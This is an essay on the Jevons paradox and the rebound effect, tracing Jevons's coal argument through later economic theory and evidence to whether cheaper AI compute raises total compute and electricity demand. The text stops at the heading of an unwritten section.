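# The Jevons paradox and whether cheaper AI compute raises total demand

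## Jevons's argument about coal and the theory of the rebound effect

The Jevons paradox is the claim that using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total than they otherwise would have. Efficiency here means useful output per unit of the resource, such as tons of iron per ton of coal. The name comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who made the argument about British coal in 1865. Energy economists took it up again around 1980, when the United States was considering efficiency standards for household appliances, and they still disagree about how often it holds. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied it to artificial intelligence.

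When a car goes further on a litre of petrol, each kilometre costs less, and some people drive more. The extra driving uses part of the fuel that the better engine was expected to save. Economists call this part, as a share of the expected saving, the rebound effect. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total fuel use is higher than it would have been without the better engine, which is called backfire. The Jevons paradox is the claim that efficiency gains cause backfire. People can drive more and still burn less petrol, so more driving alone does not show that backfire has occurred.

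### Jevons's question and his answer

In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep growing richer on cheap coal. He expected rising costs rather than empty mines. As miners dug deeper, coal would become more expensive and industry would drift towards countries where it cost less, above all the United States. The book's subject was depletion, but readers now know it mainly for the rebound effect (Missemer 2012).

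The chapter responsible, "Of the Economy of Fuel", answers an objection. Suppose coal doubles in price but engines learn to do twice the work with it. Steam power then costs what it did before, and Britain seems to lose nothing. Jevons replied that foreign manufacturers could use the improved engines too, so Britain's relative position would hardly gain. He also held that economy of fuel would increase the consumption of coal, and his reasoning for that runs as follows:

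1. The coal that an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns.
2. If a blast furnace needs less coal for the same yield of iron, profits rise and attract new capital.
3. The price of iron falls and buyers want more of it.
4. The additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saved in each.
5. Where this fails within one trade, the growth of that trade stimulates others, which burn coal as well.

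Jevons concluded that efficiency was the main cause of Britain's growing coal consumption, and that further improvements would only hasten the end of cheap coal.

Most of this argument is arithmetic and ordinary price theory. The contestable step is the claim that the extra furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gains save. Jevons supported it partly by analogy. He wrote that labour-saving machines end up widening employment, and that lower taxes and tolls bring in more gross revenue and "sometimes even nett revenues". With "sometimes", he conceded that net revenue does not always rise. A lower toll brings in more money only if it attracts enough extra travellers, and Jevons did not measure the equivalent response for coal.

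Jevons found better support in the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it: "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Between 1769 and 1830 the work that an average engine got from a bushel of coal rose nearly eightfold, and each improvement made new uses profitable. Jevons expected the steam plough, which then cost about as much as horses, to become profitable next. An efficiency gain can therefore make a whole class of new uses worth paying for, as well as slightly expanding existing ones.

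Jevons limited his claim that efficiency increases coal consumption to manufacturing. Households burned about a third of the coal, and he expected most of whatever they saved to remain unmined.

### The Scottish iron figures

Jevons's best-known example is the hot blast, James Beaumont Neilson's method of blowing heated air into the furnace instead of cold. It cut the coal needed for a ton of cast iron from seven tons to two, or two and a half. Jevons compared Scotland before and after:

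| | 1830 | 1863 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal per ton of iron | 7 tons | 2 tons |
| Pig iron made | 37,500 tons | 1,160,000 tons |
| Coal used | 262,500 tons | 2,320,000 tons |

Iron output grew about 31-fold over 33 years, or 11% a year, so coal use rose roughly ninefold even though the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds. The rise is elevenfold if a ton of iron still took two and a half tons of coal by the end of the period. Jevons put it at tenfold.

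Other things were changing in Scotland at the same time. According to an account reproduced on Old Kirkcudbright, a local-history site, ironmasters began smelting blackband ironstone, a local ore, on its own in 1825, and then adopted raw coal and the hot blast together. The hot blast suited that ore especially well, so it both saved fuel and opened up a new supply of ore. Jevons himself mentions the blackband beds, and elsewhere in the book he describes railways buying iron and carrying materials to the works more cheaply. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, a survey for the UK Energy Research Centre, argue that for steam engines too, crediting the growth in coal use to efficiency alone is misleading. Better thermal efficiency arrived along with cranks, governors and other improvements that made the engines more useful.

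The effect of the hot blast is the difference between the coal Scottish furnaces burned in 1863 and what they would have burned without it, not the ninefold rise in their coal use since 1830. Nobody can observe what they would have burned, but Jevons's table allows a rough guess. Scottish iron output grew from 20,000 tons in 1820 to 37,500 in 1830, about 6.5% a year. Had it kept growing at that rate until 1863, still using seven tons of coal per ton of iron, the furnaces would have burned about 2.1 million tons of coal. Jevons's figure for what they did burn is 2.3 million, so on this assumption the hot blast raised coal use by about a tenth. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and high fuel costs might well have stalled growth without the hot blast, in which case its effect was much larger.

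### When efficiency raises resource use

Modern economists put the contestable step in Jevons's argument as a condition on demand. People want a resource for the service it provides, such as heat, motion or light. Write S for the amount of the service, R for the resource and e for efficiency. Then

R = S / e.

If the resource is the only cost and sells at price p, a unit of the service costs p / e, so doubling efficiency halves the price of the service. How much more of it people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, η (eta): the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity, S is proportional to (e / p)^η. Dividing by e gives

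R proportional to e^(η − 1), for a fixed p.

When η is below 1 the exponent is negative and greater efficiency reduces resource use. Above 1 it is positive, and the result is backfire. For a doubling of efficiency the numbers come out like this, with the old level as 100:

| Price elasticity | Service used | Resource used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 123 | 62 | 23% |
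| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 230 | 115 | 130% |

In every row but the top one people use more of the service. Only in the bottom row do they use more of the resource. (For small gains in efficiency the rebound simply equals the elasticity. For large ones the two drift apart, which is why 0.3 gives 23%.)

The rebound is considerably weaker when the resource is only part of the cost, as it usually is. A drive uses up the car and the driver's time as well as petrol. If fuel makes up a fifth of the cost of a journey, doubling fuel efficiency lowers the total cost by a tenth, compared with a half if fuel were the only cost. At an elasticity of 1.2, travel then rises by about 13% and fuel use falls to 57% of its old level, compared with 115% under the simple formula. For a small gain in efficiency, backfire requires the elasticity to exceed 1 divided by the resource's share of the cost, which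 is 2 if the share is a half and 5 if it is a fifth. The share also shrinks as efficiency improves, so later gains lower the total cost less than earlier ones.

All of this concerns the direct rebound, which is extra use of the service that became more efficient. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos distinguish it from the indirect rebound, the energy that goes into everything else the improvement affects. A family with a better boiler may spend the savings on a flight. Insulation saves energy in a house but takes energy to make. Cheaper steel makes cars cheaper, and lower demand for fuel may reduce its price, which encourages other people to burn more. The direct and indirect effects add up to the economy-wide rebound, which determines whether a country uses more energy or less. A low elasticity for one service therefore doesn't show that total energy use will fall. Jevons's remark about one trade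 stimulating others was already a claim about indirect rebound.

### Khazzoom on appliances

In 1978 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for household appliances. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, complained that forecasters derived the savings "mechanically", taking a 1% gain in efficiency to mean a 1% fall in demand, which assumes a price elasticity of zero. Ruderman (1988), in *Do Appliance Efficiency Standards Really Save Energy?*, sets out Khazzoom's alternative, the formula above, in which the percentage change in energy use for each 1% gain in efficiency equals the price elasticity minus one. Some published elasticities for appliances exceeded 1, so on this reasoning some standards would raise electricity use. This claim went further than Jevons's, which had left out households.

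Amory Lovins, a physicist and energy-efficiency advocate, attacked Khazzoom's argument in 1988. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos count him among several critics who objected that Khazzoom had ignored the cost of the efficient appliance itself, and so may have overstated the direct rebound. Suppose a load of washing costs 20 cents in electricity and 30 cents in wear on the machine. If a better machine halves the electricity but adds 6 cents a load to the capital cost, the total falls only from 50 cents to 46, and people will do little more laundry. Jevons had seen something similar in steam engines. Where coal was cheap, a simple and wasteful engine was more economical than an efficient but expensive one.

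Khazzoom replied to Lovins in *The Energy Journal* in 1989. The capital-cost objection holds only when greater efficiency costs extra. If a new design does more with the same electricity and sells for the same price, the user keeps the whole saving, and Khazzoom's formula needs no correction for capital cost.

Other objections concern the elasticity used in the formula. Ruderman, at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, argued that long-run estimates are too high for this use because they include people buying efficient appliances in response to higher electricity prices. A household that already owns the efficient model can only change how much it uses it. Economists had also estimated these elasticities while prices were rising, and people who learn to turn the thermostat down at night may keep doing so when heating gets cheaper. The field studies that Ruderman cites found a rebound of between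 1% and 20%. Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, allowed that Khazzoom's result might occur if a standard covered only some appliances and people switched to less efficient ones outside it, but that is a problem with the standard's coverage.

Ruderman also pointed out that people who use more electricity after buying a more efficient appliance do so because they value the extra comfort at least as much as it costs them. A rebound therefore counts against efficiency standards as a way of saving energy, but it doesn't show that the standards leave anyone worse off. Later arguments about rebound often omit this point.

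### Brookes on the whole economy

From the late 1970s, the British energy economist Len Brookes made the broader claim that efficiency raises the energy use of whole nations. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos find three arguments in his work.

One argument is that better forms of energy, especially electricity, made labour and machines so much more productive that the resulting economic growth added more to energy use than efficiency saved. Brookes took the evidence from the American economist Sam Schurr, but Schurr's findings mostly concern the switch to better fuels, and a country can electrify without its motors becoming any more efficient.

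Brookes also objects to the usual way of calculating savings. Analysts multiply current output by the earlier energy use per unit, subtract actual consumption, and count the difference as energy saved. For Scottish iron in 1863, this gives a hypothetical coal use of 8.1 million tons and a saving of 5.8 million from the hot blast. But nobody would have made that much at seven tons of coal per ton of iron. If the growth in output depended on the efficiency gain, the saving is imaginary. This seems to me the hardest of Brookes's points to dismiss, though it refutes a method of measuring savings and does not establish backfire.

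The remaining argument is that when energy prices rise sharply, greater efficiency reduces the harm to the economy, which then settles at a higher level of energy use than it would have reached without the improvement. Brookes's model of this effect requires that demand for useful energy always grow faster than income. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos traced that assumption to a single study that nobody had updated.

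They judged the case for universal backfire unproven. But they accepted that energy-saving technologies often also raise the productivity of labour and capital, and that rebound can then be large even where energy is a small part of costs. They considered backfire more likely for steam engines or computers early in their spread than for loft insulation.

### Saunders's growth models

The American economist Harry Saunders named these claims the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and tested them mathematically in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth* (1992). In his formulation, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would be without them, provided real energy prices stay fixed. The name fits Khazzoom badly, since his work dealt only with direct rebound. The price condition matters because extra demand can drive up the price of energy, which removes part of the increase.

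Saunders put the postulate into the standard neoclassical growth model, in which an economy turns capital, labour and, in this version, energy into output. The answer depends on the production function, the formula linking inputs to output. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A × K^a × L^b × (eE)^s, with a + b + s = 1.

Here Y is output, A the general level of technology, K capital, L labour, E energy and e its efficiency. The exponent s is energy's share of total costs, say 5%. In this example, e doubles while capital, labour and the price of energy stay fixed.

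1. Firms buy energy until the last unit adds exactly its price to the value of output. With this function, that means they always spend the share s of output on energy.
2. With energy use unchanged for the moment, doubling e multiplies output by 2^0.05, a rise of 3.5%.
3. Energy must still take 5% of the larger output at the same price, so firms buy 3.5% more of it. That raises output a little further, and they buy slightly more again.
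4. The process settles where E is proportional to e^(s / (1 − s)). For a doubling this is 2^0.0526, or 1.037.

Energy use rises by about 4%. An engineer would have expected it to halve, so the rebound is 107%. If capital then grows in step with output, as it does in the long run of the growth model, the rise is about 5.5% instead, given a capital share of 30%.

This result follows from the assumptions of the Cobb–Douglas function rather than from data on real factories. Economists designed the function to keep each input's share of income constant. With a constant share and a fixed price, energy use has to grow exactly as fast as output, so any technical improvement that raises output also raises energy use. Saunders's simulations found this for gains in the efficiency of capital and labour as well.

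Relaxing the assumption shows what drives the result. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms can replace one input with another when relative costs change, and Cobb–Douglas fixes it at 1. A more general function, the CES (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), lets it take other values. Combining capital and labour into one input and again doubling efficiency, with a 5% energy share, gives these results:

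| Elasticity of substitution | Energy used (old level = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 72 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 104 |
| 1.5 | 151 |

Here the elasticity of substitution determines the size of the rebound, as the price elasticity did for a single service. Firms that can substitute cheaper energy services for labour and machines reorganise production around those services, while firms that cannot keep the saving. Saunders later showed that, for this function with capital and labour fixed, backfire begins exactly when the elasticity exceeds 1 minus the energy share, which is 0.95 in this example. Pairing energy first with capital or with labour instead produced backfire every time, and Saunders admitted that the choice of grouping felt arbitrary.

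The economist Richard Howarth objected in 1997 that Saunders had treated energy and the services it provides as the same thing, when services such as heat and motion also need boilers, motors and people to run them. Howarth modelled those services with fixed proportions of energy and other inputs. He found backfire unlikely, because energy is a small part of the cost of the service and the service is a small part of the cost of output. Saunders (2000), in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?*, replied that the distinction changes nothing once the model gives energy services a proper sector of their own. According to Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, that reply works by replacing Howarth's fixed proportions with another Cobb–Douglas function. The two conclusions therefore depended largely on the assumptions built into each model.

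Saunders described the 1992 analysis as "by no means proving the postulate" and claimed only that the postulate had become harder to dismiss. That caution seems right. Backfire is possible in growth theory, and the theory shows which quantity to measure, but Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found the published estimates of that quantity so contradictory that they doubted the estimates could settle the size of the rebound.

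## Evidence on backfire, and the electricity used by computing

Most disputes about the size of rebound are about how to estimate the energy people would have used without an efficiency gain. Economists can't observe that amount, either today or for Scottish iron in 1863. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) point out in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* that the ideal experiment would need two worlds that differ only in the efficiency gain. Historically, efficiency, incomes and energy use all rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

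### Driving and household energy

To estimate the rebound for a single service such as driving, economists usually measure how drivers respond to petrol prices. These prices change often, and cheaper petrol lowers the fuel cost of a kilometre, as a better engine does. The method assumes that drivers react to a better engine as they do to cheaper fuel. Gillingham and colleagues cite some studies in which drivers react less to efficiency than to fuel prices, and others in which they react as much or more. Comparing the owners of efficient and inefficient cars can also mislead, because people who expect to drive a lot tend to choose economical cars, which makes the rebound look larger than it is.

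Small and Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, allowed for that choice in a study of US states from 1966 to 2001. They estimated the rebound at 4.5% in the short run and 22.2% in the long run, after people have had time to change their cars and habits. Over the last five years of the data, the long-run figure averaged 10.7%, largely because incomes had risen. As drivers earn more, their time is worth more, so fuel is a smaller share of a trip's total cost, which includes that time.

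Estimates for household electricity are similar. Those that Gillingham and colleagues consider most reliable, from Illinois, California and Connecticut, imply a rebound of about 10%. Gillingham's team finds a range of 5% to 40% across driving and electricity in rich countries, with most results below 25%. The rebound in a German driving study was higher, at 46%, perhaps because Germans have better public transport to switch from. Estimates for poorer countries mostly fall between 10% and 40%, although the data there are worse.

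One programme had a result that looks like backfire. Mexico paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7% after households replaced a refrigerator, and it rose after they replaced an air conditioner. This is evidence against the programme as a way to save electricity, but it does not isolate the effect of efficiency, because the households also received money and the new machines may have been larger or quieter.

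### Whole economies

These estimates leave out everything that happens beyond the household, and Jevons's claim was about national coal use. Gillingham and colleagues build up an economy-wide figure from its parts. They allow 30% for consumers' own responses, including what people do with the money they save. They add 25% for the fall in energy prices when demand drops. The size of this price effect is

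demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity).

With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the rebound is 29%. It cannot reach 100% as long as supply responds to price at all. They add only 5% for faster economic growth, which brings the total to 60%. The 60% is their subjective judgement of the level that rebound will rarely exceed, and they see little support for backfire.

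The 5% is the weakest of these numbers. Gillingham and colleagues argue that growth effects are small because energy mostly complements machines and labour rather than replacing them, and they mention a simulation that sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.8. In Saunders's growth model, with energy at 5% of costs, an elasticity of 0.8 gives a rebound of 84%. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) works through a similar case, with an elasticity of 0.7 and energy at 10% of costs, and gets 83% once capital has adjusted. Gillingham and colleagues distrust such models because the choice of function largely determines the result. The objection is fair, but it also leaves their own small figure with little support.

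Steve Sorrell, who led the UK Energy Research Centre's 2007 review of rebound, took a position between the two camps. According to Stern, Sorrell concluded in 2009 that the evidence for backfire was only "suggestive or indirect", but that economy-wide rebound was probably larger than people usually assumed. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021). Of these, 21 use computable general equilibrium models, which represent a whole economy as a set of equations for industries, households and trade. Modellers run the model with and without an efficiency gain and compare the energy used. The average rebound is 58%, but when modellers vary their assumptions, the results range from about 12% to over 200%.

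A 5% efficiency gain across all industries produces a rebound of about 30% in a model of the United Kingdom and over 130% in one of Scotland. Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so there is a large market for cheaper Scottish power outside Scotland. Some of that power presumably replaces English generation, so backfire in Scotland need not mean backfire in Britain as a whole. In the UK model, the rebound for electricity rises from 21% to 47% if the workforce can grow.

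The other 12 studies use a mixture of methods, and their rebound estimates average 71%. Brockway and colleagues rightly call this average a crude indicator, since one of the studies gives national estimates ranging from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. Their conclusion that rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings is better supported than any particular percentage.

Stern, Stephan Bruns and others have tried to get an answer from national statistics with as few economic assumptions as possible. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, proceed as follows:

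1. They collect monthly figures for energy use, energy prices and GDP, and condense dozens of other economic series into two summary measures.
2. A statistical model predicts each month's values from those of earlier months.
3. They split the prediction errors into independent shocks, and treat the shock with the largest immediate effect on energy use as a change in efficiency.
4. They follow energy use for two years after such a shock to see how much of the initial fall remains.

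In France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, an estimated 78% to 101% of the energy saving from efficiency improvements is lost after two years, depending on the country. The margin of error for each country includes 100%.

The third step is the doubtful one. An unusually mild winter also lowers energy use for a few months, and energy use then recovers by itself. Seasonal adjustment corrects only for a normal winter, and the additional series cover things like prices, jobs and trade, not the weather. Unless something else in the model accounts for the dip, the recovery is indistinguishable from a rebound. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses efficiency gains that arrive together with gains in the productivity of labour or capital, a limit that matters for computing.

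*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) lets the relationships in its model change over time and again finds a US rebound close to 100%, with savings lasting at most three years. It adds less independent support than it seems to, because its efficiency shocks also come from unexplained changes in energy use. *Energy-Saving Technology Shocks, Emissions, and the Macroeconomy* (Moench and Soofi-Siavash, 2025) instead identifies the shocks using restrictions from economic theory. It finds that US emissions per person fall at first, then fully recover as GDP grows. This is more independent evidence of a large rebound, although emissions also depend on which fuels generate the electricity.

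Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Gillingham and colleagues add up the channels that someone has measured credibly, which risks leaving out growth. The statistical studies include growth but may also include recoveries unrelated to efficiency. A rebound of more than half now looks more likely than it did in 2007, at least for improvements that also cut costs, but general backfire remains unproven.

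### Two centuries of lighting

National averages can also hide large differences between services, and between the early and late years of the same service. Lighting has the best long-run record of price and consumption. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) found that the price of light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while consumption rose about 40,000-fold.

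If the lower price explained all of that growth, the average price elasticity would be about 1.3, enough for backfire. But the British economy also grew roughly sixty- to eightyfold. If demand for light would have grown in step with income anyway, the elasticity drops to about 0.8, and efficiency saved energy. The evidence from these two centuries is consistent with either conclusion, depending on how much of the growth is attributed to income.

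Fouquet and Pearson separated the two influences statistically and let both change over time. The price elasticity peaked at 1.7 in the second half of the nineteenth century, when gas and then electricity brought bright light to people who had lived with candles. It fell quickly to below 1 in the twentieth century. People who already light every room have little reason to buy more light when it gets cheaper. Jeffrey Tsao and colleagues (2010) instead fitted a single relationship to data from three centuries and found that societies spend a constant share of GDP on light, around 0.7%. That implies an elasticity of 1 throughout, which means that greater efficiency saves no energy. However, a single relationship for the whole period cannot show demand becoming saturated, and Gillingham and colleagues doubt that such historical data can isolate the effect of efficiency at all.

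### Computing before the AI boom

Efficiency has improved far faster in computing than it did in lighting. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011) that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since 1946, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. At that pace, efficiency improves about eightyfold in a decade. Koomey and the engineer Samuel Naffziger later reported that since about 2000 the doubling time for computers at full load had lengthened to 2.7 years, which reduces the improvement to about thirteenfold in a decade. Lowering the voltage as transistors shrank had been a main source of the savings, but chip makers could no longer keep doing so.

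People were already arguing publicly in 1999 about whether demand would outrun these gains. That May, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that computers of all kinds used 13%. They expected the digital economy to use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the inputs and found the internet figure about eight times too high. For example, Huber and Mills had allowed 1,000 watts for a typical computer and its accessories, several times the real figure. Ten years later, data centres used about 2% of US electricity. Huber and Mills were right that the use of computing would grow rapidly, but they started from inflated figures and gave too little weight to falling energy use per task.

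The same thing happened worldwide in the following decade. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates by Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020) that the work done by data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to roughly 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). The energy needed per unit of work must therefore have fallen by about 84%, or 20% a year. This was partly because chips improved, but operators also ran several jobs on each server and moved work from companies' own server rooms to very large data centres that use little energy for cooling.

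### Electricity use since 2017

That stability has ended. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. The standard source for the United States is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's December 2024 report. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses that report and the IEA's 2025 projection.

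| | Earlier | Recent | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 205 TWh (2018) | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh (2030) |
| United States | 76 TWh (2018) | 176 TWh (2023) | 325–580 TWh (2028) |

The US range means growth of 13% to 27% a year. Such projections deserve some caution after the experience of 1999, but these start from a much better estimate of current use.

AI's share of the electricity is uncertain. The growth in electricity use began around 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and Rottenberg and colleagues attribute it to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI. Estimates of the share differ widely because operators publish little about individual workloads and researchers disagree about which computing counts as AI.

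Wiesner and colleagues expect efficiency gains to do less to hold down electricity use than they did before 2018. Cooling and other overheads in the largest data centres already use only about a tenth as much electricity as the computers, and hardware efficiency is getting harder to improve. They also argue that demand no longer has natural limits. People can watch only so much video, whereas a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering, tends to give better answers the more computation it uses. Buyers could therefore find a use for almost any amount of computing, but they may not be willing to pay for it. If electricity per unit of work falls in step with the price, backfire occurs only when cheaper computing makes buyers spend more in total.

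He and colleagues also estimate how AI would change energy use outside data centres. Full adoption in US commercial buildings, industry and transport would raise those sectors' energy use, across all fuels, by about 630 TWh a year, with a 90% range from about 150 to 1,200. Nobody has measured the rebound from AI in these sectors, so they borrow figures from other technologies. At the middle of their ranges, AI cuts transport's energy use per unit of activity by about 20%, and activity then grows by about 70%. That is a far stronger response than the driving studies found, although AI might save drivers' wages as well as energy. The same paper also converts the borrowed figures more cautiously, which halves the total.

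### What the rise in electricity use can show

Efficiency and electricity use have both gone up since 2017, as efficiency and coal use did in Jevons's Scotland. It is tempting to conclude that efficiency caused the increase. The years from 2010 to 2018, for which estimates of both work and electricity exist, show how little the totals can settle. Efficiency rose about 6.1-fold, and electricity use went from 193 TWh to 205. The rebound depends on how much work data centres would have done at the old efficiency:

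| Growth in work without any efficiency gain | Electricity in 2018 without the gain | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 193 TWh | 107% |
| 50% | 290 TWh | 65% |
| 100% | 387 TWh | 44% |

Smartphones and online video were spreading quickly in those years, so some growth would have happened anyway. Backfire therefore looks unlikely, though nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

Slower efficiency gains could also explain the later growth in electricity use. Between 2010 and 2018, computing work grew by about 26% a year and efficiency by about 25%. If the work had kept growing at 26% after 2017 while efficiency gains slowed to 13% a year, electricity use would have risen by about 12% a year, which is the IEA's figure, without any acceleration in demand. Electricity use would then be rising because efficiency is improving too slowly, which is close to the opposite of the Jevons paradox.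 Demand for AI has surely added to the growth, partly because the models have become more capable and partly because companies are building ahead of their rivals. We can't tell from total electricity use how much each of these factors contributed.

Over the whole history of computing, backfire is much harder to deny. ENIAC, an American computer from 1946, drew about 150 kilowatts, so the electricity that data centres used in 2024 could run about 300,000 ENIACs around the clock. If computers had never improved, hardly anyone would have paid to run that many, just as hardly anyone could afford to run Savery's steam engine. As with lighting, the early gains created the demand, but this does not mean that the next gain will also raise electricity use.

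Even over the long run, energy efficiency explains only part of the growth in computing's electricity use. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of computing, a small improvement that saved electricity alone would cause backfire only if the price elasticity of demand were above 10. But smaller transistors made each computation cheaper to buy as well as to power, so the total cost fell much further than electricity savings could have lowered it. How much AI use raises electricity demand therefore depends mainly on how buyers respond to the full price of computing, of which electricity is a minor part.

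## Nadella's claim and the evidence on AI prices, use and spending

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said matched OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. Rogelberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*, reported that DeepSeek had developed an earlier model, V3, for $5.6 million, compared with the $100 million OpenAI spent training GPT-4. If good models needed so little computing, the world might need far fewer chips. On 27 January shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 13% before the stock market opened, and Microsoft's fell 3.8%.

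The same day, Nadella wrote on LinkedIn, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would "skyrocket". Microsoft stood to gain if he was right, because it rents out computing power and would recover the cost of the data centres it was building only if demand kept growing.

Nadella's prediction that AI use will skyrocket is weaker than the Jevons paradox, which also requires the total amount of computing, or compute, to rise. Suppose models become ten times as efficient, prices fall by the same factor, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.8. People then use 6.3 times as much AI, but total compute falls by 37%. That increase in use would fit Nadella's prediction, but the fall in compute would give Nvidia's shareholders reason to worry.

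For greater efficiency to raise total compute and energy use in the way Jevons described, four things have to be true:

1. Efficiency gains lower the price that buyers pay.
2. The price elasticity of demand is above 1.
3. Lower prices caused the growth in use, rather than merely coinciding with it.
4. Growth in AI use means growth in compute and energy.

### What has happened to prices

AI companies mostly charge developers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A token from a better model is worth more, so economists also track the price of a fixed level of ability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks this price using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

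*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token barely changed in 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers used the efficiency gains to move to better models instead of paying less per token. On an index of ability where the best model scored just over 0.7, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December.

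In 2026 the average price fell as well. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that it fell 41% between March and September among customers of Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software. On OpenRouter it fell 83% between January and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). But the best models became more expensive. The venture capitalist Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

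Efficiency is only one reason to cut a price. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by about 80%, and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. It credited more efficient serving, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that work on the low-level code that runs on its chips helped cut serving costs by 20%, and that experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would account for a cut of roughly 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% must have come from other savings or from OpenAI's profit margin.

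### How strongly buyers respond

Anyone with enough chips can run an open model, so several companies often sell the same one at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate the price elasticity of demand for tokens. They had 32,539 observations, each recording one company's sales of one open model on one day. The estimate depends on what they compare:

| Comparison | Price elasticity |
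|---|---|
| All open models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Companies selling the same model | 1.08 |
| Changes in one company's price, relative to others selling the same model that day | 1.11 |

The figure of 0.55 is too low because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides part of the response to price. Comparing sellers of the same model avoids this problem. The standard error on 1.11 is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5.

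Even 1.11 probably overstates how much the whole market responds to price. Imagine two companies that each sell 100 tokens of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more tokens, 10 of them to its rival's customers. The elasticity of its own sales is about 1.1, but total sales rise only from 200 to 201. If both companies cut their prices by 10%, neither takes sales from the other, and the market elasticity is about 0.1. OpenRouter's software can also send requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so some of the measured response involves no decision by the customer.

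Demirer's team therefore reads the result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run, but demand may respond much more in the long run. A company won't redesign its product within a day of a price cut, and daily data can't capture what it does a year later. In Small and Van Dender's study of driving, the long-run rebound was about five times the short-run one.

Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang (2026) give a reason to expect demand for AI to respond strongly to lower prices in the long run. In their model, which they call a structural Jevons paradox, cheap tokens change how developers build software. They can replace a single question to a model with an agent that plans, uses tools and checks its own work, which takes far more tokens.

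Suppose a company can answer a customer's complaint with a single request of 2,000 tokens, or with an agent that uses 200,000 tokens and gives an answer worth 50 cents more. At $10 per million tokens, the single request costs 2 cents and the agent costs $2, so the company chooses the single request. At $1 per million, the agent costs 20 cents, and the company switches. It now pays a tenth as much per token but uses 100 times as many, so it spends ten times as much on each complaint.

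This resembles Jevons's account of the steam engine, but the jump happens once. If the price halves again, the company in the example keeps using 200,000 tokens and pays half as much, unless a still more demanding use of AI has become worthwhile. The elasticity can be far above 1 at one price and close to zero at a lower one, so a single estimate may be a poor guide to the effect of the next price cut.

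### Whether lower prices caused the growth

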